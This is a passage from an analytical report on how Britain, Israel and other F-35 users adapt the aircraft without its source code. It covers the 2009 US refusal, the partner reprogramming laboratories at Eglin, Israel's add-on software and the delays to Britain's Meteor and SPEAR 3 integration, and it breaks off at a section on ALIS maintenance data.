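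In November 2009 Schreiber said that the United States would not give the source code to any partner, including Britain. The published texts suggest that Moore and colleagues were wrong to see this as reopening a dispute that the two leaders had resolved in 2006. The texts settle what Britain should be able to do with the aircraft but not how, so the United States could refuse the code without breaking any public promise. Only the classified annexes could show whether it had promised more in private.

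### How strong was Britain's position?

Britain's $2 billion gave it little leverage by 2006, because it had committed the money to the development phase years earlier. Its planned order of 150 aircraft gave it more, but still limited, leverage. According to GAO figures from March 2006, the order made up less than 5 percent of the 3,165 aircraft that the United States and its partners expected to buy. The US Marine Corps also needed the F-35B, so the version Britain had chosen would probably have survived a British withdrawal.

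The more serious danger for Washington was the effect of a British withdrawal on the other partners. Aviation International News reported that Britain was the only partner so far to have stated a firm requirement for an aircraft of this kind. Norway and Denmark were inviting information from rival manufacturers. If Britain, the largest foreign contributor, had left over technology, governments that had paid far less would have had to explain why they expected better treatment, and each departure would have raised the price for those that stayed. Program officials told Warwick that they hoped an agreement with Britain would lead to similar agreements with the other partners.

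British troops were fighting beside Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan, and ministers wanted something in return, according to Dawn's *UK, US lock horns over plane tech issue* (2006), a report from the Guardian's news service. Senior American aerospace executives were pressing the White House to compromise. In Britain, the Conservative opposition backed Drayson, and a parliamentary motion supporting his position attracted 25 signatures (UK Parliament, 2006).

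The carriers greatly weakened Britain's position, because it was planning two 65,000-ton ships around the short-takeoff F-35B. Moore and colleagues wrote that without that aircraft, the ships risked becoming "floating platforms", or Britain would have to redesign them, for example by adding catapults.

The possible replacements all lacked the F-35's stealth and had other serious drawbacks. The French Rafale M was already flying from a carrier, and Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program* repeated a newspaper report that France had made an unexpected verbal offer of up to 150. The Rafale was the most plausible substitute because Britain and France were cooperating on their future carriers, but it needed a catapult. The American F/A-18 Super Hornet also needed one, and buying it would have left Britain subject to the same export rules. Britain had a large share in the Eurofighter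 Typhoon and could expect much more say over its design, but no carrier version existed. Defense Industry Daily thought that creating one would be a major undertaking and might require changes to the ships. The Times reported that the government was also considering keeping its Harriers in service for longer, which would have suited the decks but only postponed the decision.

American negotiators could see all of this, as well as the ministry's own reassurances. The day after Drayson's testimony, BBC News' *US and UK clash over fighter jet* (2006) quoted a ministry spokesman who was confident that the minister would "find a way through". The threat was credible enough to involve the president and to produce written commitments that other partners could also ask for, but probably not to force the release of code that the United States was determined to keep.

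### Later attempts to ease the rules

After the ITAR waiver failed, the two governments signed the US–UK Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty in 2007. It was meant to let approved companies and government bodies exchange many defense goods and technical data without individual licenses. In 2010 the Senate had still not approved it, and the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee complained about the delay. Moore and colleagues doubted that anyone could say the treaty would have changed the American position on the source code.

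The treaty finally took effect in 2012, but the United States exempted some technologies, which still needed ordinary licenses. These included technology specific to stealth and the more advanced forms of sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors into one picture. Both are central to the F-35, so the treaty helped Britain least with the technology it had found hardest to obtain.

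A broader exemption followed under AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Since September 2024, approved users in the three countries have been able to transfer many ITAR-controlled items to one another without a license. The State Department again excluded a list of technologies. For items not on the list, the US government must still agree to disclosure even though no license is needed.

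## The refusal of 2009 and the laboratories offered instead

In 2006, Jon Schreiber saw no problem in meeting Britain's requirements, but in November 2009 he told Reuters that no partner would get the F-35's source code. "That includes everybody," he said. He admitted that the decision was not popular among the countries that had helped pay for the aircraft. Israel, which was considering a purchase, had also asked for the code.

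Schreiber said the program had met all the partners' requirements and had given them ways to upgrade their aircraft without the code. He said nobody was completely happy, but everybody was satisfied and understood. Instead of releasing the code, the United States would set up a "reprogramming facility", probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, as Cenciotti reported in *F-35 JSF* (2009). Staff there would update the software and send new operational flight programs to every country flying the aircraft.

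### Britain's reply

The British defense ministry answered on 7 December. *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, a Reuters report by Rhys Jones, opened by saying that Britain was confident of receiving the software code. The ministry's words, as Jones quoted them, referred to data and did not mention code. The ministry said that Britain had "the JSF data needed at this stage of the programme" and expected to keep receiving the data it needed for operational sovereignty. It described this as the basis of the 2006 agreements.

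Schreiber had refused to share the source code but promised other ways to upgrade the aircraft. The ministry said it expected "data", which could mean test results, descriptions of how parts of the aircraft connect, or mission data files. The two statements conflict only if "data" included the source code, as Reuters assumed. The vague word probably suited the ministry, which would otherwise have had to explain why Britain had signed the production memorandum without the code.

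Britain may have been promised more in private. *Impact of U.S. Export Control and Technology Transfer Regime*, written for Cranfield University by Moore, Ito and colleagues (2011), reports interviews with British participants in the program. One official said that some agreements on access to source code were in writing, but doubted that Britain would get all the software it needed. Another described a bilateral agreement, signed alongside the production memorandum, that Britain regarded as morally if not legally binding. Britain could therefore have had a written promise of particular pieces of code, and Schreiber's refusal either broke that promise or did not apply to that code.

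It is much less likely that Britain already had the full code. In *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, the slides for their 2010 paper, Moore, Young and colleagues stated that Britain "got access to JSF source codes in 2006". But after interviews a year later, the same team concluded that Britain was still waiting to see whether it would get the access it required. In 2010 the House of Commons Defence Committee also noted outstanding technology transfer issues that were "of key importance" to the program's success.

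### Reasons for keeping the code

Reuters did not quote Schreiber giving a reason for the refusal. The closest thing to an official explanation came from Lockheed Martin spokesman John Kent, who said all the partners recognized how complex and highly integrated the software was. He said the program planned to upgrade the aircraft for all its users together, which would keep the F-35 up to date and help the program meet its cost targets. He did not cite secrecy as a reason.

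The program's later record supports the argument from complexity. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment for fiscal year 2025 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports that Lockheed Martin's own engineers had planned three test iterations of one software version and had needed at least thirteen. During the year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports against that version, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. A British team editing its own copy would have faced the same difficulties with fewer engineers and fewer test aircraft.

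Separate national versions would also have cost more, because each would have needed its own tests. Lockheed Martin wanted to keep the fleet uniform, but it never entirely was. In 2025 the program was developing software for two generations of onboard computers at once and was behind schedule on both. National versions would have made this problem worse.

Neither complexity nor cost explains why partners were refused read-only access to the code, because a country that only wanted to look for hidden functions or understand why a system had failed would not have created a second version to test. Secrecy is a better explanation, but in 2009 it came from commentators. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) presented the refusal as a way to keep the software from a hostile or competing nation. This is plausible, because someone who knew how the software recognizes a target could work out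 what it would miss, and each additional government holding the code would give spies another place to look for it.

Flight safety is another inferred reason for the refusal. Joel Johnson, an analyst quoted in Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*, called the source code "kind of the holy grail" because it controlled everything from weapons integration to radar and flight dynamics. A mistake in the flight dynamics code could cause a crash. That is a strong reason to stop partners from editing the flight controls, but a weaker reason to deny them access to the code that identifies radars.

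The refusal may simply have followed standing policy. Tortorano wrote in *Eglin getting two new F-35 labs* (2015) that the Pentagon never shared source code for any American weapons system. In practice the rule must have had exceptions, since an industry representative told Moore and colleagues that his or her company had eventually received the source code it needed for its work. American officials could apparently give a supplier some of the code while withholding the full code from the supplier's government.

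Defense Industry Daily raised the possibility of a commercial motive. It noted that it was unclear from the reports on what terms allies could use the new facility, or whether Lockheed Martin could stall upgrades that might help competing products. British companies had similar suspicions. One told the Cranfield researchers that its American partner had excluded it from F-35 software work on security grounds. It never got a clear explanation from the partner or the US government, and suspected a business decision. James Arbuthnot, who chaired the Defence Committee, blamed individual officials for being unhelpful and did not believe that Washington was deliberately using its export rules as a trade barrier. The evidence for a commercial motive is therefore mostly competitors' suspicions, although Lockheed Martin did benefit, because customers that cannot change the software themselves have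 to pay someone who can.

### From a radar signal to a file on the aircraft

The facility Schreiber described would have distributed new versions of the core software. The laboratories partners eventually got at Eglin make mission data files, and Lockheed Martin still writes the core software. Much of the partners' freedom to adapt the aircraft therefore depends on what they can do with those files.

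Work on a mission data file begins with intelligence about a region. Besides enemy radars, the file covers terrain, missiles, enemy fighters, friendly forces, neutral forces and commercial aircraft, according to Tortorano. In 2015 the American laboratory was preparing twelve files for twelve regions. Lieutenant Colonel David Perez, whose squadron ran the laboratory, said the F-35's mission data was roughly twice the size of the F-22's and ten times that of the F-15, an older fighter.

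Programmers then turn the intelligence into entries that the aircraft can use. These entries help it identify signals and also determine what it searches for and when, as Risma explained in *53rd Wing delivers F-35 mission data file to Norway*. A poor file can therefore make the aircraft misidentify a radar or miss it altogether. The laboratory combines several files into a package called a mission data load.

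Testing starts on the ground with electronic warfare equipment from the aircraft. Robert Kraus, director of the American-run Partner Support Complex at Eglin, described the method in Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. Simulators feed threat signals into the equipment while a master computer runs the scenario. Staff watch a copy of the cockpit display to see what a pilot would see, and other computers record the results. An engineer can then compare the radars in the scenario with those the equipment detected and identified.

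A laboratory cannot reproduce everything an aircraft meets in the air, so the Americans also test new loads in flight. An Air Force test unit with some Navy staff does this work, according to a passage from a Pentagon test report that a contributor copied into the aviation forum thread *This really is a turkey isn't it?*. The Pentagon's test office approves the unit's plans.

Once the laboratory issues a file, the squadron loads it from a portable hard drive before a flight, according to an Australian defense minister's statement in The Diplomat's *Australia and UK Open F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory in US* (2020). After landing, pilots review their recordings and tell the programmers how well the file worked, and the programmers use the comments to improve the next file.

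### How long the work takes

A small correction takes far less time than a complete load. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* reported that an update usually took days or weeks after the F-35 detected a new radar signal, and described a planned test of a system that could reduce the wait to hours.

A new version of the core software requires much more work. DOT&E's fiscal year 2017 report, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, estimated that the American laboratory would need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified load for Block 3F, the version that completed the development phase. In another report, DOT&E did not expect the first validated Block 3F loads before June 2018.

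Norway nevertheless received Block 3F mission data on 26 October 2017, eight days before its first three aircraft landed at Ørland Air Base. The test office was estimating when loads would be ready for demanding operational trials, so the Norwegian file had probably been tested less. Risma, writing for the American unit that supplied the file, mentioned no limitations.

Poor equipment slowed the American laboratory. The Pentagon had budgeted $45 million for upgrades in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, but the program office failed to start the contracts. The laboratory later bought 16 better signal generators, which could imitate individual radars more accurately but were too few to simulate a dense modern air defense. In its fiscal year 2020 report, DOT&E found that the laboratory still could not fully test loads under realistic conditions. The program office had also cut funding for flight tests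 of new loads. These findings concern the American laboratory, and those built for the partners may have been better or worse equipped.

Partners would still depend on Lockheed Martin even with more equipment. In 2017 the late delivery of Block 3F software delayed work on the mission data, because programmers have to build and test each load for a particular version of the core software. A partner with an excellent laboratory still has to wait for that version. In fiscal year 2025 the program fielded no new combat capability.

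### Who shares a laboratory

Lieutenant General Chris Bogdan, then head of the program office, announced in October 2014 that partners would get their own laboratories. These would take over some of the work of the American laboratory, which had been making files for three US services. The new laboratories let partners modify their data packages without the source code, and Tortorano described the plan as a compromise with those that had wanted the code for that purpose.

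| Laboratory | Users | Reported staff |
|---|---|---|
| US Reprogramming Laboratory, Eglin | US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps | 140 in 2015 |
| Australia, Canada and United Kingdom Reprogramming Laboratory, Eglin | The three countries in its name | More than 100 in 2020 |
| Norway Italy Reprogramming Laboratory, Eglin | Norway and Italy | 8 Italians; Norwegian number not published with it |
| F-35 Reprogramming Laboratory, Point Mugu, California | Japan and Israel at first, with others to follow | Not published with the plan |

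The laboratory groups did not follow the partner levels. Britain, the only Level I partner, shares a laboratory with two Level III countries, and Norway, also at Level III, shares one with Italy. Britain and Australia split the cost of their laboratory equally, according to Shephard Media's *Australian, UK F-35 Reprogramming Lab opens*, although Britain had paid about fourteen times as much cash towards development. Japan and Israel, which were never partners, also got to use a laboratory. Paying more towards development evidently did not buy Britain or Italy a better place in this arrangement.

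Neither partner laboratory has Denmark or the Netherlands in its name. The Americans activated the Partner Support Complex in 2016. When it supplied Norway, it was responsible for programming mission data for all eight partners. After Turkey's removal, it served seven.

The American laboratory cost $300 million and belongs entirely to the US government. In 2015 its staff was about half Air Force and half Navy, and included engineers, intelligence specialists, test managers and contractors. Perez said the partner laboratories would employ people from the countries concerned alongside US government personnel and American contractors.

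British and Australian officers run the laboratory their countries share with Canada. When it formally opened in February 2020, a British wing commander, Gerry McCormack, commanded it and an Australian, Joseph Bennett, led the engineering. AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020) reported that the facility cost $200 million and that its staff included Lockheed Martin employees. Bennett said the team had had little or no experience with the F-35 two years earlier. McCormack acknowledged that the files were not yet perfect but were improving rapidly.

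Canada took longer to join because it had backed away from buying the aircraft. The laboratory kept Canada in its name, but the first two Canadian officers arrived only in summer 2024, as King reported in *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* (2024). Canada planned to send six or seven more people a year from 2025, until it had more than twenty. It wanted them to start learning before its own aircraft arrived.

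Norway and Italy opened their laboratory in June 2019, according to Aviation Today (2023), and formally accepted it in September 2021. The first Italian had come to Eglin in 2017, and the team later grew to eight. The Italians finished the first file they made themselves ahead of schedule, but Lieutenant Colonel Alessandro Macculi, who led the team, said it would have taken much longer without American knowledge and training. Even with a laboratory and a staff, Italy needed several years and considerable help before it could make its own files.

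### What a partner can do on its own

Official accounts make large claims for the partners' independence. Janes reported that the British, Australian and Canadian laboratory lets those countries reprogram their mission data quickly for "sovereign missions". The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Norway Italy Reprogramming Lab Formally Accepted* (2021) similarly refers to Norwegian and Italian "sovereign mission data". Shephard Media listed the work for British and Australian aircraft as developing, verifying, validating and issuing the mission data files.

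This gives a partner considerable control. Its staff can choose which region to work on first, add a radar that matters more to their country than to the United States, and revise a file after their pilots complain about it. The published descriptions neither mention nor rule out American approval for each file. They also leave open how much American intelligence goes into a partner's files and whether Washington restricts how that intelligence is used.

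The location of the work is a clearer restriction. Aronson, writing for the US Air Force, reported that US policy requires F-35 mission data to be developed in the United States. Britain therefore cannot simply move its equipment and staff to a British base and continue there. A country preparing for an operation that the US government opposed would have to write its mission data files on an American base, probably alongside American colleagues, and would find it hard to keep its plans secret.

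The laboratories also depend on outside companies and American contracts. According to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*, US Naval Air Systems Command awarded Lockheed Martin up to $213.3 million for engineering, maintenance and a new production and test line at the laboratory that Britain shares. The work is due to be completed by July 2027. Jennings (2023) reported that another Lockheed Martin contract would bring the laboratory to full operating capability for Block 4. BAE Systems was due to help maintain the threat simulators for the American and partner laboratories.

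If Washington closed a partner's laboratory, the files already on the partner's aircraft would presumably keep working. They would become less useful as opponents changed their radars, and the partner would have no obvious place to make new ones. Partners can control what goes into the files, which covers the kind of change forces need most often, but they do this work in Florida with American equipment and so have much less independence than Drayson demanded in 2006.

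### What British participants told Cranfield

The Cranfield researchers published their study in May 2011, more than three years before Bogdan announced the partner laboratories. Of their sixteen British participants, nine came from industry and seven from government. Fifteen gave interviews, and one answered in writing. All except Arbuthnot then rated a series of statements from 1, for strong disagreement, to 10, for strong agreement. The averages in the table leave out anyone who answered "do not know":

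| Statement about the American requirements | Industry average | Government average |
|---|---|---|
| They had a clear rationale | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| They caused major delays | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| They created substantial extra work | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| They made it harder to obtain necessary technical data | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| They complicated work with other companies | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| They damaged working relations with American officials | 3.0 | 3.0 |
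| They will seriously harm Britain's ability to support the aircraft | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| They make me question British participation in US-led programs | 3.5 | 4.1 |

With so few people, these averages can be misleading. On technical data, three government officials chose 3 and two chose 8, so their average of 5.0 suggests a mild indifference that none of them expressed. On delays, three industry representatives chose 10, while three others chose 1, 2 and 3. One person changing their answer could move an average by a full point.

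The researchers chose people who dealt with the American rules in their work on the F-35, so the sample may overrepresent those with complaints. Companies could also review and edit their employees' comments before publication, officially to protect sensitive information, which may have removed some criticism. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more interviews and that the ratings were milder than what people had told them. They suspected that one statement had confused respondents, who might support the purpose of the rules but dislike how officials applied them.

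The interviews are more useful for showing how the rules could cause trouble. Participants generally estimated that the US government took six to nine months to process an F-35 request. One company had been waiting 14 to 16 months for permission to hold workshops with its suppliers. When a fire destroyed a supplier's facility, another company decided that waiting for it to be rebuilt would be easier than getting approval for a replacement. However, one company had never had a request refused, which is consistent with the high approval rate for British licenses.

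The ratings did not cover the source code, and interviewees' views on it varied widely. Arbuthnot considered it critical, because without it Britain would need American approval for upgrades and would be "at the mercy of the U.S." But he said Schreiber's announcement was not a major concern for his committee at the time, though it could become one as Britain's purchase decision approached. One government official thought Britain might not mind having upgrades done in the United States if they were better done there. Another wanted an exit strategy in case the assurances on operational sovereignty proved worthless.

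Industry was just as divided. The company that had received the code it needed reported no current problems, but another said it had never been given access to the software. Its representative expected that British firms would not fully understand what the systems were doing when something failed. A third company planned its work assuming it would not get the code, and either found complicated workarounds or left the work to American firms.

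One industry representative doubted that the code alone would let Britain add equipment to the aircraft effectively. The representative thought Britain might also need its own facility in the United States, which would be expensive and might exclude British companies. Britain got a facility in Florida, but it was for mission data and did not come with the code.

Few participants wanted Britain to stay out of American programs, despite their complaints. Three of the nine industry representatives gave the lowest possible score when asked whether their experience made them question British participation. One government official predicted that Britain would not have "sufficient operational sovereignty" over the F-35, but believed it was too far into the project to change course.

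## How Israel and Britain add their own equipment without the code

A mission data file can help an F-35 identify a new radar, but it cannot make the aircraft work with a foreign radio or fire a foreign missile. Israel and Britain wanted to add their own equipment, but neither had the source code. Although Israel never became a partner, it persuaded Washington to let it run Israeli software beside the core software. Britain, the only Level I partner, chose two missiles from the European manufacturer MBDA and wanted both on its F-35s by December 2024, but they were still in testing nearly two years after that date.

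### What Israel asked for

American officials were at first reluctant to let Israel into the program because they feared that classified technology might leak to countries such as China, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Refuses to Allow Israel to Join Joint Strike Fighter Program*. Israel was then considering the lowest level of participation, which cost $200 million and offered project information but no influence over the aircraft's requirements. It eventually joined as a security cooperation participant for about a quarter of that.

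In 2010 Israel became the first country to choose the F-35 through a foreign military sale, according to National Security Journal. Israel received its first aircraft in 2016 and now has 48. It calls its version the F-35I, or Adir ("mighty one").

Besides the source code, Israel wanted its own electronic warfare equipment, which detects, jams or deceives enemy radars. According to 19FortyFive, a defense news site, Israel expected air defenses to improve until stealth alone no longer protected the aircraft. The United States objected to an Israeli system, and the two sides compromised on add-on hardware from Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, that would plug into the aircraft's main mission computer. The National Interest's *Israel's F-35I Adir* describes the software side of the same compromise, in which Israel would leave the core systems alone and add its changes on top of them.

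Israel also wanted its own communications. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed a system for the F-35I based on software-defined radios, which engineers can reprogram to change their signals without replacing the hardware. IAI says the Israeli Air Force can quickly add applications that connect to "core services" through protocols written for its own use. It is unclear whether those services belong to the American software or to IAI's network. Shephard's *F-35I C4 system enters production* reported that the design would allow rapid changes to software and hardware.

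### Adding software to a closed core

Benni Cohen, who ran the IAI division responsible for the system, compared the Israeli software to an iPhone app. A developer can write an app that uses the phone's camera without seeing Apple's source code, because Apple publishes an interface, which specifies the requests an app may make and the form of each reply. The app sends requests and receives pictures, while the phone's own software operates the camera.

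The details of the F-35I's interface are secret, but a simplified example shows how one could work. Suppose an Israeli ground station finds a missile launcher and sends its position to the aircraft:

1. The added radio receives the message, and Israeli software decodes it.
2. The Israeli software requests the aircraft's own position, and the core software supplies it in an agreed format.
3. The Israeli software works out the launcher's distance and direction, then sends the core a request to show a symbol on the pilot's display.
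4. The core checks that the request is valid and draws the symbol.

Israeli engineers could rewrite their part of this exchange whenever they liked, for example to handle a new type of message from the ground. Added software can therefore do more than a mission data file. The engineers would need the description of the interface but not the source code behind it. The arrangement also protects Israel's secrets, since Lockheed Martin does not need to know how the Israeli radio link works.

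But added software can use only what the interface provides. If the core does not pass on the radar's raw measurements, Israeli software cannot analyze them. If Israel wanted the core to combine the ground station's report with the aircraft's own sensor readings in a new way, Lockheed Martin would have to change the operational flight program. The designers also have to limit what the added software can demand, so that a fault in it does not slow down or crash the core.

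A new version of the core can also stop the added software from working if it changes a message format or replies a fraction of a second later than before. National Security Journal quotes a Defence Blog report that Israel needs dedicated engineering work to keep its systems compatible with the American updates. Israel can change its own software when it chooses, but it also has to respond whenever Lockheed Martin changes the core.

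### How independent the F-35I is

Israel has its own F-35I test aircraft at Tel-Nof Airbase. Jennings reported in *Israel receives F-35I testbed to develop national capabilities* that the air force uses it to develop and test Israeli equipment at home, and that the air force said it greatly increased the service's independence. A country with such an aircraft can test a change without waiting for a place in the American test schedule.

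Lockheed Martin still does some of the work. In February 2018 Janes reported a $147.96 million contract for Israeli upgrades within a software package called Block 3F+. The contract included modification kits, electronic warfare analysis and certification that the aircraft could safely carry and release weapons unique to Israel. Israel therefore relied on the same American company as Britain for at least some of its weapons.

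Israel still relies on Lockheed Martin to modify the F-35I's software. In April 2026 the Pentagon awarded the company another $11.4 million to continue this work until March 2030, according to Chomsky in *Lockheed Martin awarded contract to advance software modifications for Israel’s F-35I Adir*. Israel pays the full cost, but the US government manages the contract as a foreign military sale, so it could presumably delay or stop the work.

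The boldest claims about Israeli independence concern maintenance. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, relayed a report from the American site The War Zone that Israel alone had negotiated the right to install its own software and to operate outside the logistics systems ALIS and ODIN. According to the report, Israel could also carry out depot-level maintenance, the heaviest kind of repair, by itself. 19FortyFive also listed maintenance in Israel as a privilege few customers have. The claim about the logistics network is third-hand and deserves more caution. Even if it is true, Israel could still need American spare parts.

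### Britain's two missiles

Britain already flies the F-35 with a missile that the American services did not develop. Janes reported that Britain's F-35Bs carry ASRAAM, a short-range air-to-air missile made by MBDA, and Paveway IV guided bombs. Lockheed Martin must have made any changes these weapons required to the core software. A country can evidently add a weapon without the code if the Americans agree to do the work and find time for it.

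Meteor, the first of the two new missiles, is designed to shoot down aircraft beyond the pilot's sight. Most air-to-air missiles burn their fuel early and then coast, but Meteor's engine can keep producing thrust late in the flight, when a target is trying to escape. British Typhoons have carried it since 2018, long before the F-35 could use it. In 2017 Britain awarded a first contract, worth £41 million, to integrate Meteor with the F-35, and it added funding in 2021, according to Shephard's *MBDA’s Meteor completes first F-35B test flight*.

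SPEAR 3 is a small jet-powered missile for attacking air defenses and vehicles on the ground, and each F-35B should be able to carry up to eight. Britain arguably needs it more urgently than Meteor. Britain already has the American AIM-120D for long-range air combat, but its Paveway IV bomb has too short a range for pilots to attack ground defenses from a safe distance.

The Ministry of Defence originally needed both missiles by December 2024, but by July 2025 it expected neither to be in full service before the early 2030s, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. Calibre Defence reported in *No Spear 3 for British F-35B before 2030* that Maria Eagle, a defense minister, had given the same estimate for SPEAR 3 in May 2025 but warned that the dates were "draft and of low confidence" until the ministry finished a review.

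Another minister, Luke Pollard, has since given an earlier date for SPEAR 3, saying the program aimed to field it from the financial year 2028–29 and would upgrade it later, UK Defence Journal reported. His mention of upgrades suggests that he meant the limited version, which the auditors noted the ministry was trying to bring forward. The full missile could still arrive in the early 2030s, which remains the latest official estimate for Meteor.

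In early 2026 a Royal Navy pilot made the first F-35B flight with SPEAR 3, carrying four inert missiles fitted with recording equipment, according to DVIDS's *F‑35B achieves first flight with the UK's precision long-range strike missile*. The next steps are to test the missile with the aircraft's mission systems and to release it in flight.

Meteor is further ahead. It first flew on an F-35B by February 2025, and on 7 October 2026 a test pilot released one from the aircraft's internal weapons bay. Its motor stayed off and its control surfaces did not move. The test was meant to show that the missile would fall clear of the aircraft, and Soha's *Thử nghiệm lịch sử* reported that engineers would also use the data to improve their aerodynamic models. The team still has to release more missiles under different flight conditions and then fire live ones.

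### What caused the delays

The auditors gave different reasons for the two delays, and UK Defence Journal's *MPs warn F-35 jet faces critical gaps and rising costs* reported similar findings about SPEAR 3 by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee:

| Possible cause | Meteor | SPEAR 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4 and the shared program | Low priority; too few opportunities for integration | Integration moved from Block 3 to Block 4; software problems in the shared program |
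| Supplier and contracts | Not named as a cause | Supplier short of qualified staff; contract did not prioritize delivery; late American component |
| British funding | Not named as a cause | Not named as a cause |
| Lack of the source code | Not named as a cause | Not named as a cause |

Delays to Block 4 affected both missiles. In 2013 the ministry expected the whole package by 2022, but the program office now expects to finish it in 2033. The auditors blamed the delay on problems with the technology and the growing number of capabilities the partners had requested.

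For Meteor, the main shortage was of testing capacity. The program office controls the laboratories and test aircraft that Britain needs to integrate a weapon. Molinelli (2025), in *The NAO exposes the problems of the UK F-35 Lightning Force*, explained that the few aircraft with the right instruments were already overloaded with Block 4 work. The missile itself was finished, so access to a test aircraft probably mattered more than anything its maker, MBDA, could have done.

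SPEAR 3 would have been late even if Block 4 had arrived on time, because MBDA had not finished developing the missile. But a finished missile would also have had to wait for upgrades to the aircraft. Airforce Technology's *UK test SPEAR-3 on F-35B for first time* reports that SPEAR 3 needs the processing power, data links and software interfaces of Block 4 and of Technology Refresh 3, the new set of onboard computers that much of Block 4 depends on. Airforce Technology's *Snapshot* reported that only 13 of Britain's 47 F-35Bs had those computers in June 2026. The other 34 would need new hardware before they could use the missile as intended, even after the test team had cleared it.

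British budget cuts had clearer effects elsewhere. The ministry cut £1.5 billion from the F-35 budget in 2010 and later delayed seven aircraft to save money. In 2021 it also paused work for three years on a facility for checking that its aircraft remained stealthy. This saved £82 million in the short term, though the ministry knew it would cost more in the end. The facility was due to open in 2021 but will not open until the 2030s. Until then, Britain plans to send two aircraft a year to a similar facility in Italy.

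A lack of funding also delayed a stopgap for SPEAR 3. In July 2025 the auditors found that the ministry had not funded a request for American Small Diameter Bombs. By 30 April 2026 the ministry had approved the purchase of a newer version, the Small Diameter Bomb II, according to a letter described in UK Defence Journal's *UK sent carrier to sea without enough F-35 spare parts*. Britain will buy it through a foreign military sale.

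The source code alone would not have ended either delay, because Britain would still have lacked its own means of testing the changes. For SPEAR 3, Britain would also have needed the new computers and a finished missile.

Still, without the code, Britain had no alternative when the shared program gave its missiles low priority. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, told the Public Accounts Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that when he led the air force, his biggest worry about the F-35 was its lack of a standoff weapon. His staff were trying to speed up the work, but some of it depended on parts of the American program that "we are unable to influence directly".

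The delay has also made Meteor less valuable to Britain. According to OKdiario's *Goodbye to the Meteor upgrade*, Pollard said in 2026 that Britain would drop the missile's planned mid-life upgrade and invest in a successor instead. Britain still plans to put Meteor on the F-35B, but by the early 2030s the missile will have been flying on Typhoons for more than a decade.

Other countries may benefit from the work. Italy is paying to integrate Meteor on the F-35A, and Greece, which has ordered that version, already owns Meteors for its French-built Rafales. Stoxos' *Οι Meteor στα F-35 ενισχύουν το αίτημα της Πολεμικής Αεροπορίας* (2026) noted that Greece would still need the right software, several approvals and a decision to buy. But Greece could use an integration that two partners had paid for, whereas IAI built the Israeli communications system for Israel alone.

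### Why Israel got more freedom

Israel's advantage is mainly in software, since the two countries are closer in other respects:

| | Israel | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed contribution to development | About $50 million | $2,056 million |
| National software beside the core | Communications and electronic warfare | No similar arrangement announced |
| National weapons | Lockheed Martin contracted to certify them | ASRAAM in service; Meteor and SPEAR 3 in testing |
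| Testing | Own test aircraft in Israel | British test squadron in California; missile trials in Maryland |
| Heavy maintenance | In Israel, reportedly without outside help | Repair and stealth-coating facility at RAF Marham |
| Seat on the program's governing board | No | Yes |

Britain paid about forty times as much as Israel towards development, so money cannot explain the difference. Israel paid for its own modifications, which gave Lockheed Martin a reason to do them, but Britain also paid to integrate Meteor and still did not get enough time on the test aircraft.

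Being a customer may have helped Israel. It could negotiate terms before ordering any aircraft, whereas Britain had joined early and was already planning its carriers around the F-35B. Israel could also arrange work under its own contracts, without the agreement of eight other governments. But Japan, South Korea and the other foreign military sales customers could have bargained in the same way, and if The War Zone is right, none of them got the same freedom.

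The type of equipment explains some of the difference. Engineers can keep a communications system largely separate from the core and connect the two through a few agreed messages. A missile has to draw power and receive target data from the aircraft, then leave the weapons bay without hitting it, so adding one requires more work on the core and many more test flights. The add-on approach therefore suited Israel's radios but not Britain's missiles. When Israel wanted its own weapons on the aircraft, it too paid Lockheed Martin to certify them.

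Britain also seems to have wanted something different. The ministry now describes its aim as "freedom of action", the ability to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses. The auditors say this requires British mission data, training for pilots and engineers, a way to check the aircraft's stealth, and maintenance. They do not list national software or new weapons. By this definition Britain has most of what it wanted, although it still depends on the shared program for every upgrade.

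Britain had good reason to accept a common aircraft because its companies gain from a large, uniform fleet. They make at least 15 percent of every F-35 by value and have won £22 billion in contracts. Israel cared more about controlling its own electronic warfare equipment, which Israeli companies were ready to supply.

The early fears about leaks to China suggest that Washington did not simply trust Israel more. Add-on software suits a relationship with limited trust, because the United States could let Israel add equipment without showing it the core software. Israel's political support in Washington probably helped it obtain the arrangement, though Britain also had strong support there, including from Congress.

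Britain's high rank was also temporary. Its $2 billion gave it 25 percent of the votes on design and development, according to the National Audit Office, but its Level I status ended with the development phase in 2020. By the time Meteor was waiting for test flights, Britain had 38 people in a program office of about 2,000 and was paying 4.6 percent of the shared costs, while the United States was paying 81.9 percent. British officials now worry that slow orders are further weakening Britain's influence. When the auditors reported, Britain had contracts for only 48 of its planned 138 aircraft, while Norway, which joined at Level III, had received all 52 of its aircraft.

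## Control of the maintenance data that F-35s send to the United States

Allies that accepted American limits on what they could add to the aircraft also worried about the data it sent out. The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) collected records from every F-35 and sent many of them to a Lockheed Martin hub in Fort Worth, Texas.

Besides logging faults, the system had applications that squadrons used to plan missions, order parts, look up repair instructions and track the training of pilots and mechanics. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) counted more than 65 of these applications. The system's software ran to 8 million lines, about the same as the figure usually given for the software on the aircraft.

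### From the aircraft to Fort Worth

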